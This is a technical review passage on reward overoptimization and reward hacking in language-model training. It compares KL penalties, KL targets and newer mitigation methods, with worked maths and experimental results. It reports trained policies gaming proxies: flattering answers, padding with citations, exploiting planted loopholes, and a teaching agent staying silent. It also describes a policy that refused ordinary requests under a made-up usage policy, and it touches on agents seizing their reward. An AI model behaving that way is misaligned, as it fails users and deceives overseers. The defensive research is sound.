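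Khalaf and colleagues give an example that can be solved exactly. The proxy reward is u, and the gold reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Gold reward is highest at u = 0.92 and falls to zero at u = 1, the highest proxy reward. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)]. It is 0.19 for a single sample, peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100. The peak occurs at a KL divergence of only about 1.6 nats.

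For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts the temperature until proxy and gold scores are uncorrelated among the responses that the method would select from each set of candidates. Above that temperature, responses with higher proxy scores still tend to be better, so lowering the temperature helps.

The search for the best n in best-of-n sampling relies on a theorem that average gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded gold reward, but that is too broad. Suppose responses have a gold reward of 1 between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. The average gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it has more than one turning point. The theorem holds if gold reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy quantile increases.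 Developers should therefore plot average gold reward across the full range of n before trusting a single solution.

In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, a reward model fitted to human preferences. Overoptimization was more pronounced when they reversed a quarter of the labels or used less data. In some runs, gold reward fell from the first extra sample, so drawing a single sample was best. In others, it stayed flat or fell and then rose at large n. Where gold reward had a peak, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature roughly matched best-of-n's peak gold reward, then stayed nearly level as n increased.

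The main difficulty is getting enough gold scores. The test had them for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, which a gold model can supply but human raters can't. Random sampling also wastes most of the labels. At n = 100, 63% of the winners come from the top 1% of responses, but a random sample of 1,000 scored responses contains only about ten of these. A developer who relies on human raters should therefore have them judge mostly high-scoring responses and correct for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

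### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

All of these experiments used a model as the judge. Three used reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. None collected new human judgments of the optimized responses, so the curves show how a proxy diverges from another model's judgments.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The riddle in their paper has the same problem. The gold model scored the pothole answer (0.55) above the standard answer, a sponge (0.48), so even a policy with the best gold score would have answered the riddle incorrectly.

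A gold model is also likely to make the proxy look safer than it is. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from transferring. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score keeps rising even as readers become less satisfied. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different model families, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. The 2022 labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas human annotators disagree. The experiments with noisy labels suggest that this disagreement makes a proxy less robust.

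There is stronger evidence that a peak exists than for where it lies. A peak appeared across several model families, with two kinds of judge, and in methods with and without a reward model. A developer can use a gold model to compare proxies and narrow the choice to a few checkpoints or values of n. Human raters should then choose among those, and they may well prefer one that comes before the gold model's score peaks.

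How much pressure a proxy reward withstands also depends on the policy being trained. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they caution that their scaling laws may break down for models that are.

### Verifiable rewards and agents

A checker for mathematics or code has no set of preference comparisons, so the rule that ties the budget to log M doesn't apply directly. Whether gold reward still falls as optimization pressure increases depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes.

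*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares random and systematic checker errors by training a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Accuracy reached 44.4% with an exact checker, compared with 18.3% for the untrained model with three worked examples in its prompt. When the checker gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, the improvement was 91% as large in one run and 106% as large in another, so the errors did not measurably reduce it. When the checker rewarded only the answer's format, the improvement was 30% and 16% as large, although 97% of the model's answers had the right format.

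Random errors do little harm because the policy can't learn to produce them. They resemble regressional Goodhart, in which noise weakens the proxy without reversing its direction. But the policy can learn to exploit a systematic error. Accuracy under the format-only reward still ended above its starting point, so in this experiment the reward wasted optimization pressure but did not lower gold reward.

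*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a fall in true reward. The experiment trained the same policy for 150 steps against several degraded checkers while an exact checker scored every response. Under a checker that was too lenient, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 while the true reward dropped from 0.73 to 0.67, and in a second run it ended at 0.64. The policy had learned to add citations, which the lenient checker did not penalize. The length of its answers stayed unremarkable, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the change. Another checker with a different flaw did no harm, so the effect depended on the type of error.

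Very strict rewards can fail in the opposite way, by giving the model too little to learn from. When the same experiment rewarded only the final outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the true reward drifted to 0.71.

Reward can rise for the wrong reasons even when it comes from a formal proof checker. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes RL on programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check that code satisfies a written specification. The reward rose quickly, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish better verification ability, because a policy can also raise its reward by writing valid syntax, exploiting quirks of the prompts, or altering the problem in ways that pass the checks against cheating.

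These experiments show that a flawed checker can produce the same kind of gap between proxy and gold reward as a learned reward model, but not that the gap follows the same laws. Pass-or-fail rewards stop exerting pressure once every response passes, and nothing similar happens in the 2022 curves.

There is less evidence about agents, which take many actions before receiving a reward. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, but their own experiments cover only single replies. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites work in which an independent panel did not confirm the gains reported by a weak verifier, and the gap between the two assessments widened as training continued. The survey adds that training moves a policy toward situations where the verifier is wrong, so a one-time correction stops holding after the next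 round. HedgeTune, which measures the peak on the reference policy's responses, would therefore need to measure it again after each round of training.

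## KL penalties and KL targets against learned rewards

Developers who know roughly how much optimization pressure a proxy reward can withstand still need a way to keep training within that limit. They usually use a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language-model judge.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

For one prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of response y, p the trained policy and q the reference policy. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

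Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖q)

To find the best possible policy, define

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[Z p\*(y)/q(y)]. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β Σ p(y) ln[Z p\*(y)/q(y)] − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)] = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*)

because the q(y) terms cancel. Z doesn't depend on p, and the remaining divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

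Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a vague one, a helpful one and a flattering one that the reward model badly overrates.

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Helpful | 1 | 1 | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Flattering | 3 | −1 | 1% | 11% | 54% |

At β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.39 × 2.72 = 1.06 and 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.20. Their sum is Z = 1.86, and dividing each weight by Z gives the percentages. The average gold reward rises from 0.38 to 0.46 at a KL of 0.27 nats. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the KL to 1.97 nats. The average proxy reward more than doubles, from 0.89 to 1.99, but the average gold reward falls from 0.46 to −0.15.

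Halving β has such a large effect because the odds of one response relative to another change by a factor of exp(reward difference/β). The flattering response scores 2 points more than the helpful one, so its odds relative to the helpful one rise 7.4-fold at β = 1 and 55-fold at β = 0.5.

The change can be abrupt when bad responses are rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a reference policy that gives overrated bad outputs with a small total probability ε, where the proxy scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. At the optimum, bad outputs take up half the probability when β = γ/ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.1% and γ = 1, that value is 0.145. Bad outputs make up 13% of responses at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. (The paper multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so its β is the inverse of the one here.)

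### Why β is a price and not a cap

β has units of reward per nat. At the optimum, a little more divergence would add proxy reward at a rate of β per nat. Before that point, each extra nat adds more than β, so moving further increases the penalized objective no matter how far the policy has already moved.

A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for almost any divergence. If the reference policy exploits a flaw in the reward model once in a million responses, a policy that always does so has a KL of 13.8 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.4 points of reward, so an exploit that scores 3 points more than an ordinary response still increases the penalized reward.

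The KL at the optimum also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward in the three-response example while keeping β at 1 gives the results in the β = 0.5 column, with seven times the divergence. With normally distributed rewards, doubling their spread quadruples the divergence. If retraining the reward model spreads its scores more widely, the same β constrains the policy less.

GRPO complicates the relation because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of responses. If the trainer adds the KL term to the loss after that division, the penalty per nat, measured in the original reward points, is β times the standard deviation. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 points per nat when the group's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.01 points when it is 0.1. The penalty therefore weakens as responses earn more similar scores, which often happens when the policy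 nears the top of the reward's range.

The final distance from the reference also depends on the length of training, because the formula describes the end point and a run may stop long before reaching it. A short run with a weak penalty can finish closer to the reference than a long run with a stronger one.

Resetting the reference further weakens the penalty for moving away from the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) shows this from the formula for the optimum. The first stage multiplies each probability by exp(r/β). If the result becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages, the optimum matches that of a single stage with coefficient β/k. In the three-response example, two full stages at β = 1 produce the distribution in the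 β = 0.5 column, where the flattering response is the most common.

### Aiming at a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training. After each round, the controller computes the relative error

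e = (measured KL − target) / target

and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then sets the new β to β(1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after 35 rounds. At a measured KL of 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. These small steps keep a single noisy measurement from disrupting training, but they let the policy overshoot the KL target for a while.

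With a fixed β, the KL that the policy reaches depends on the scale of the reward. The controller removes this dependence by adjusting β to keep the KL near a target. If someone doubles all the rewards, the controller raises β until the KL returns to its target.

The controller doesn't impose a maximum, however. When the KL is below the target, it lowers β, which lets the policy move further from the reference. If gold reward peaks at 6 nats and the developer has set a target of 10, the controller will move the policy past the peak. In theory, it offers no better trade-off between reward and KL than a fixed penalty, because the best policy at any KL is still the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β) for some β. Its advantage is that it brings a run close to a chosen KL without a search over β.

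### How clipping differs

PPO and GRPO also limit policy changes by clipping, which developers sometimes mistake for a KL limit. Both algorithms can make several updates on one batch of responses. For each token, they compute the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

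If a token had a probability of 10% at sampling and its response has a positive advantage, the objective gives no incentive on this batch to raise the probability above 12%. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it ends at 8%. The probability can still move past these limits, even within a batch, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the ratio resets to 1. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds goes from 10% to 62%. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves on one batch but not how far it drifts over a run. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

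### Whether a penalty improves the result at equal KL

A strong enough KL penalty always reduces how far the policy moves from the reference policy. To test whether the penalty also improves gold reward at a given KL, researchers can plot gold reward against KL for several values of the penalty coefficient β. If the curves coincide, stopping an unpenalized run at the right KL gives an equally good policy.

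In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended only on the KL reached, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using language models as judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against these smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the top score from their own judge while the gold judge's scores collapsed.

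To test whether a KL penalty would help, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges (14 billion parameters) at β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every β. Judge size made more difference, with larger judges generally delaying the hacking and raising peak gold reward.

The result is a reason not to rely on commonly used values of β, but it doesn't show that KL limits in general are useless. Liu and colleagues report these runs' scores but not their KL, so the penalties may never have held the policies close to the reference. Their version of GRPO standardizes the rewards and applies the penalty separately, so the penalty would have weakened relative to the reward as scores bunched near 9. A large enough β would have prevented the hacking, though perhaps only by preventing learning. The sweep also covers only one policy and one judge.

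The same study shows that a gold judge can also give high scores to bad responses. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept gaining gold reward, and the gains accelerated after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's responses and found that it refused ordinary requests, made up a usage policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty. The reference model presumably gives such responses very low probability, so a penalty would discourage them, but the sweep didn't cover reasoning judges. A future test would need human readers, because the gold score rose as the responses became useless.

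Ackermann and colleagues provide evidence for penalties. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of user instructions, against reward models fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

| Policy size | Win rate before RL | RL without penalty | RL with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
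| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped all these runs early, based on the win rate during training. Even at their best checkpoints, the runs without a penalty trailed by 4 to 9 points, a larger gap than expected if a penalty only replaced early stopping. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the researchers picked the best of two to five values of β for each model size, while the runs without a penalty had no β to tune. An unpenalized policy may also pass its peak between evaluations. The comparison isn't at equal KL, so it doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, but it suggests that a penalty can help even a developer who already stops early.

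In another test, Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct solution. The accuracy of a policy of the same size started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without a KL penalty and rose to 55.5% with β = 0.05. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 20.7% without the penalty and 24.2% with it, a small difference given the variation between seeds. In the smaller policy's unpenalized runs, accuracy peaked early and then declined. Early stopping might have prevented much of that loss, so this test mainly shows that the penalty slowed a harmful drift.

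Their experiments with reference resets give more direct evidence on whether KL alone determines gold reward. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, they used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, a tuned penalty with a fixed reference reached a win rate of 62.2%, while resets reached 78.1%. Resets also clearly beat the fixed reference for two of the three other models, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

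In theory, resetting the reference should be equivalent to lowering β. In one comparison on Pythia 1B, five resets at β = 0.3 led to about the same proxy reward as a fixed reference at β = 0.06, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher. On a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model, resets outperformed every fixed β tested. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resetting did.

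The path training takes can therefore affect gold reward even when the proxy reward and the theoretical optimum are the same. The finding of Gao and colleagues holds for the fixed penalties in their setup, but not in general. However, resets require many more gradient steps.

### Limiting which changes the policy makes

A KL penalty is the same for each nat of divergence, whether the change improves the answer or exploits the learned reward. Three methods from 2026 try to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, using the slope of the reward, the reliability of individual scores, or the direction of the weight updates.

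**Gradient regularization** favors policies whose proxy reward doesn't change sharply when the weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often at narrow peaks of the proxy reward. Suppose two nearly identical responses differ by 3 points under the reward model, which implies a 95% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If responses this similar can differ by at most 1 point in true reward, the real chance is at most 73%, so the reward model must be overstating the difference. A policy on a flat part of the proxy reward should produce few such pairs.

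The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. To estimate the effect with little computation, it computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It then uses the difference between the two gradients, which measures how steeply the gradient is changing, to correct the update. In one setup, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

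On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization without a KL penalty reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the pipeline twice more for the middle size, and gradient regularization won all three runs by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did better than either method.

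The KL baseline in these tests was reasonably well tuned. The researchers tried five values of β for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest, and they also tuned the learning rate. However, they put the penalty in the loss, and Shah and colleagues got better models on mathematics by putting it in the reward. Gradient regularization beat the KL baseline by more in the tests with a mathematics judge, at 67.8% against 55.5% for the larger policy and 41.0% against 24.2% for the smaller. Those margins are less reliable because the researchers kept β at 0.05 without tuning it. They also didn't tune the strength of the gradient regularization.

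The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. For example, a reward model that gives a little extra credit for every additional sentence has no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

**SignCert-PO** works on individual responses instead. The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training makes that response more or less probable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse that sign.

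The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights, w. A response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, so it equals w multiplied by the difference between the response's features and the group's average features, h̄. Changing w by a distance ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that reverses the sign is therefore

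Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is 2 units from the average features and the second is 10. Then Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the first and 0.5/10 = 0.05 for the second. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still reinforces the first response, though less strongly, and makes the second less probable, even though the reward model rated both equally. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch gets a negative multiplier.

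Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with three other methods for limiting reward hacking.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
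| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the best win rate in every setting except TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where another method reached 78.3%. It added almost no time per step. With Pythia 1B, the baseline's gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then declined. That peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so the baseline would not have matched SignCert-PO even if training had stopped at the peak.

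The baseline looks weak, though. In the Pythia 1B test, it used β = 0.01 and reached 21.0%, compared with 60.0% for SignCert-PO. Ackermann and colleagues searched β values from 0.03 to 0.08 for the same model and task, and reached 62.2% with ordinary penalized training. This suggests that much of the 39-point gap comes from a penalty that was too weak. The two setups are similar but not identical, so the comparison doesn't prove that a tuned penalty would match SignCert-PO.

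SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty either. In a sweep of β on Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO and the method it was compared with both collapsed at β = 0.001, while SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01. Ono and colleagues conclude that SignCert-PO and the KL penalty complement each other.

**Trusted-direction projection** restricts the weight updates themselves. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first trains the model briefly on clean examples. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix of weight changes into separate directions ordered by size, and keeps the largest few as trusted directions. During RL, the method projects every gradient onto these directions and discards the rest. If the only trusted direction is horizontal and a gradient points 3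 units across and 4 units up, only the 3 units across remain.

Their motivation is that the main direction of weight change shifted more in a run with reward hacking than in a clean run. They measured the similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means no change. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers fell below 0.1.

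Deng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true reward on problems without it.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
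| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection's main benefit was preventing the collapse, since stopping ordinary RL at its peak would have given 0.505, only a little below the best projected run. With one trusted direction, the policy did not learn to exploit the loophole within 400 steps. With five or ten, it learned to do so after about 200. Using fewer directions gave more protection but a lower peak.

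These experiments can't show whether projection is better than a KL limit, because every method used a penalty with β = 0.001 and Deng and colleagues did not try other values. They describe the work as preliminary. The reward came from mathematics problems with a planted loophole, not from a learned reward model. Projection also needs clean training examples that represent the intended task, since it discards useful updates in any direction those examples don't cover.

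Gradient regularization outperformed a tuned KL penalty on AlpacaFarm but only delayed the collapse here. A loophole that reliably earns reward may be one of the flat but wrong regions that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. A developer choosing among these methods therefore needs to test them on the kind of exploit the reward is likely to have, and compare them with a KL penalty tuned with the same effort.

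## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Suppose a developer goes further than a penalty and enforces a cap, so that the policy's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds K nats. The case for trusting the resulting model rests on three premises:

1. The reference policy behaves acceptably.
2. The proxy reward is accurate for policies near the reference.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference is near it.

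If all three premises hold, a policy within the KL limit that earns more proxy reward than the reference should also be acceptable, and probably better, but each premise can fail.

A cap guarantees a limit on how far the average gold reward can fall, whatever the proxy rewards. The σ√(2K) bound on gains also applies to losses, provided that very low gold rewards are rare enough under the reference. With a cap of 1 nat, the average gold reward can fall by at most 1.4 standard deviations. This guarantee is weak, because if gold rewards are normally distributed, a fall of that size puts the average gold reward at the reference's 8th percentile.

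### Whether a small KL means similar behavior

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can have a low KL while making a few responses far more common. Suppose the reference gives some response with probability one in a billion, and training raises that to 5.9% while scaling down the probability of every other response by the same factor. By the formula used for pass rates, the KL is 0.059 ln(59,000,000) + 0.941 ln 0.941 = 1.056 − 0.057 = 1.00 nats. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows the response to become 59 million times as common. A service that gives a million answers a day would produce it about once every three years before training and 59,000 times a day afterward.

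Making a rare response much more common adds little KL divergence because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly. Even a one-in-a-trillion response can reach 4.3% of outputs under a limit of 1 nat. Under a limit of 21 nats, the policy could give the one-in-a-billion response every time, and some of the RLHF runs described earlier reached about 100 nats. If a 1-nat limit applies to the average over prompts, the policy could also give that response to every question on a topic that makes up 4.8% of prompts and leave all other answers unchanged.

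A cap on the probability ratio rules this out. If no response may become more than e (2.72) times as probable, the one-in-a-billion response stays below three in a billion. Such a cap also keeps the KL at or below 1 nat, but a KL cap of 1 nat doesn't limit the ratio to e.

A KL cap does completely exclude anything the reference would never write, but language models give nearly every text some tiny probability.

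These figures describe how much change a cap permits, but RL may not produce that much. R1-Zero's entire training run used about 5.3 million scored responses, so a response that initially had a one-in-a-billion chance would probably not have been sampled early on. It could still gradually become common if milder versions of the same behavior also earned reward.

### Whether the proxy is accurate near the reference

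*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can be extremely close to the reference and still exploit errors in the proxy. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its upper tail is heavier than exponential.

A heavy-tailed error generally makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. A policy can exploit this by giving all responses that score above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t, where c is the desired gain, and scaling down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The favored responses score at least t, so they add roughly c or more to the average reward. If their total probability under the reference policy was s, the KL divergence is about (c/t) ln[(c/t)/s] nats. With a heavy tail, ln(1/s) grows more slowly than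 t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

The table shows this for c = 10 and a reference policy whose chance of a reward above t is 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, new policy | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 |

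Increasing c raises the gain, and raising the threshold then lowers the KL, so proxy reward can grow without limit while KL approaches zero. If the tail were exponential, the KL would stay near c nats at any high threshold. The construction also works for language models because next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over complete responses.

The new policy in the last row behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. If the true utility is light-tailed, average utility can barely rise when the KL is this close to zero. The proxy score then rises hugely with almost no benefit to users, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't show that utility falls below the reference's level. Whether it does depends on how harmful the remaining 0.1% of responses are.

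The result reverses if utility V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the optimal policy's average utility without limit. That policy reweights responses by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so utility rises as if the developer had optimized it directly. If V and X are both standard normal, average utility increases by 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

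The error must be independent of utility for this to hold. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The error varies widely for responses with utility between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Selecting for extreme proxy scores therefore picks responses with utility between −1 and 1 and large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average utility then tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because selection still favors the upper end of that range, but in either case it stops growing.

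They also use dependence between error and utility to explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Responses with large errors may have features that make them worse.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

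To probe the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and this would raise average reward by only about 0.026. With the same KL, a developer could select the top one in 600,000 ordinary responses. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out an exploit that requires less KL.

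Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem covers only one family of high-scoring policies, the harmful low-KL ones, and that RL may well arrive at others. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, possibly along with utility. A bounded reward prevents the unlimited gain but not overoptimization. In the earlier three-response example, the flattering response scored only 3 points and still dominated at β = 0.5. Bounding can also distort the goal. If the reward is trading profit, for example, clipping it makes very large gains and losses count no more than those at the limit.

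Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fixed cap or a KL target. Once a policy reaches the KL limit, it can still increase the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but this requires additional KL. To stay within the limit, it must either exploit the proxy less often or give up some of the quality of its other responses. When the exploits already earn very large rewards, giving up quality loses less proxy reward than exploiting less often. They therefore think utility will likely end near the reference policy's level, but they offer this as a simplified model, not a proof.

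### Whether the reference policy is acceptable

A limit on divergence keeps a policy near its reference even if the reference is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a divergence penalty leads to near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough.

When the reference imitates people whom developers trust, a policy can have a small KL to the reference and an infinite KL to the people, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the imitation takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. The KL from the people to the imitation, which training on their behavior reduces, is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitation has zero KL to it but infinite KL to the people, because it sometimes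 takes an action they never take.

The paper's main theorem shows that an ideal learner would leave such openings too. The learner considers every program that could explain the behavior it has seen, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One program predicts human behavior. Another predicts the same behavior until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts actions that maximize reward.

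These two programs have made identical predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish them. If the second is 30 bits longer, the learner must still give it about one billionth (2⁻³⁰) of the weight of the first. When the event occurs, an RL policy can switch to maximizing reward, and this adds at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to its total KL divergence from the learner, however long it continues. The extra length depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions.

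More training data hardly helps, because there are always events that have not happened yet. The simplest of these becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows to infinity. The safe KL budget grows just as slowly. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because a capable agent could secure it only by taking control of its own reward. No real language model is an ideal learner of this kind.

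Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model leaves similar openings. They used RL to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the pretrained language model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. Mixtral also wrote the student's replies, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher when those replies were positive. The researchers had difficulty finding a KL penalty that allowed learning but limited exploitation, so they built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation into the policy.

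With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came early, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it kept the silence going only part of the time.

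GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons against the 20-nat teacher and 85% against the 10-nat teacher. When conversations were made longer under the same total KL budget, empty responses were at least as frequent, even though the KL per token fell. A low KL per token therefore gives little assurance about an agent that acts for a long time.

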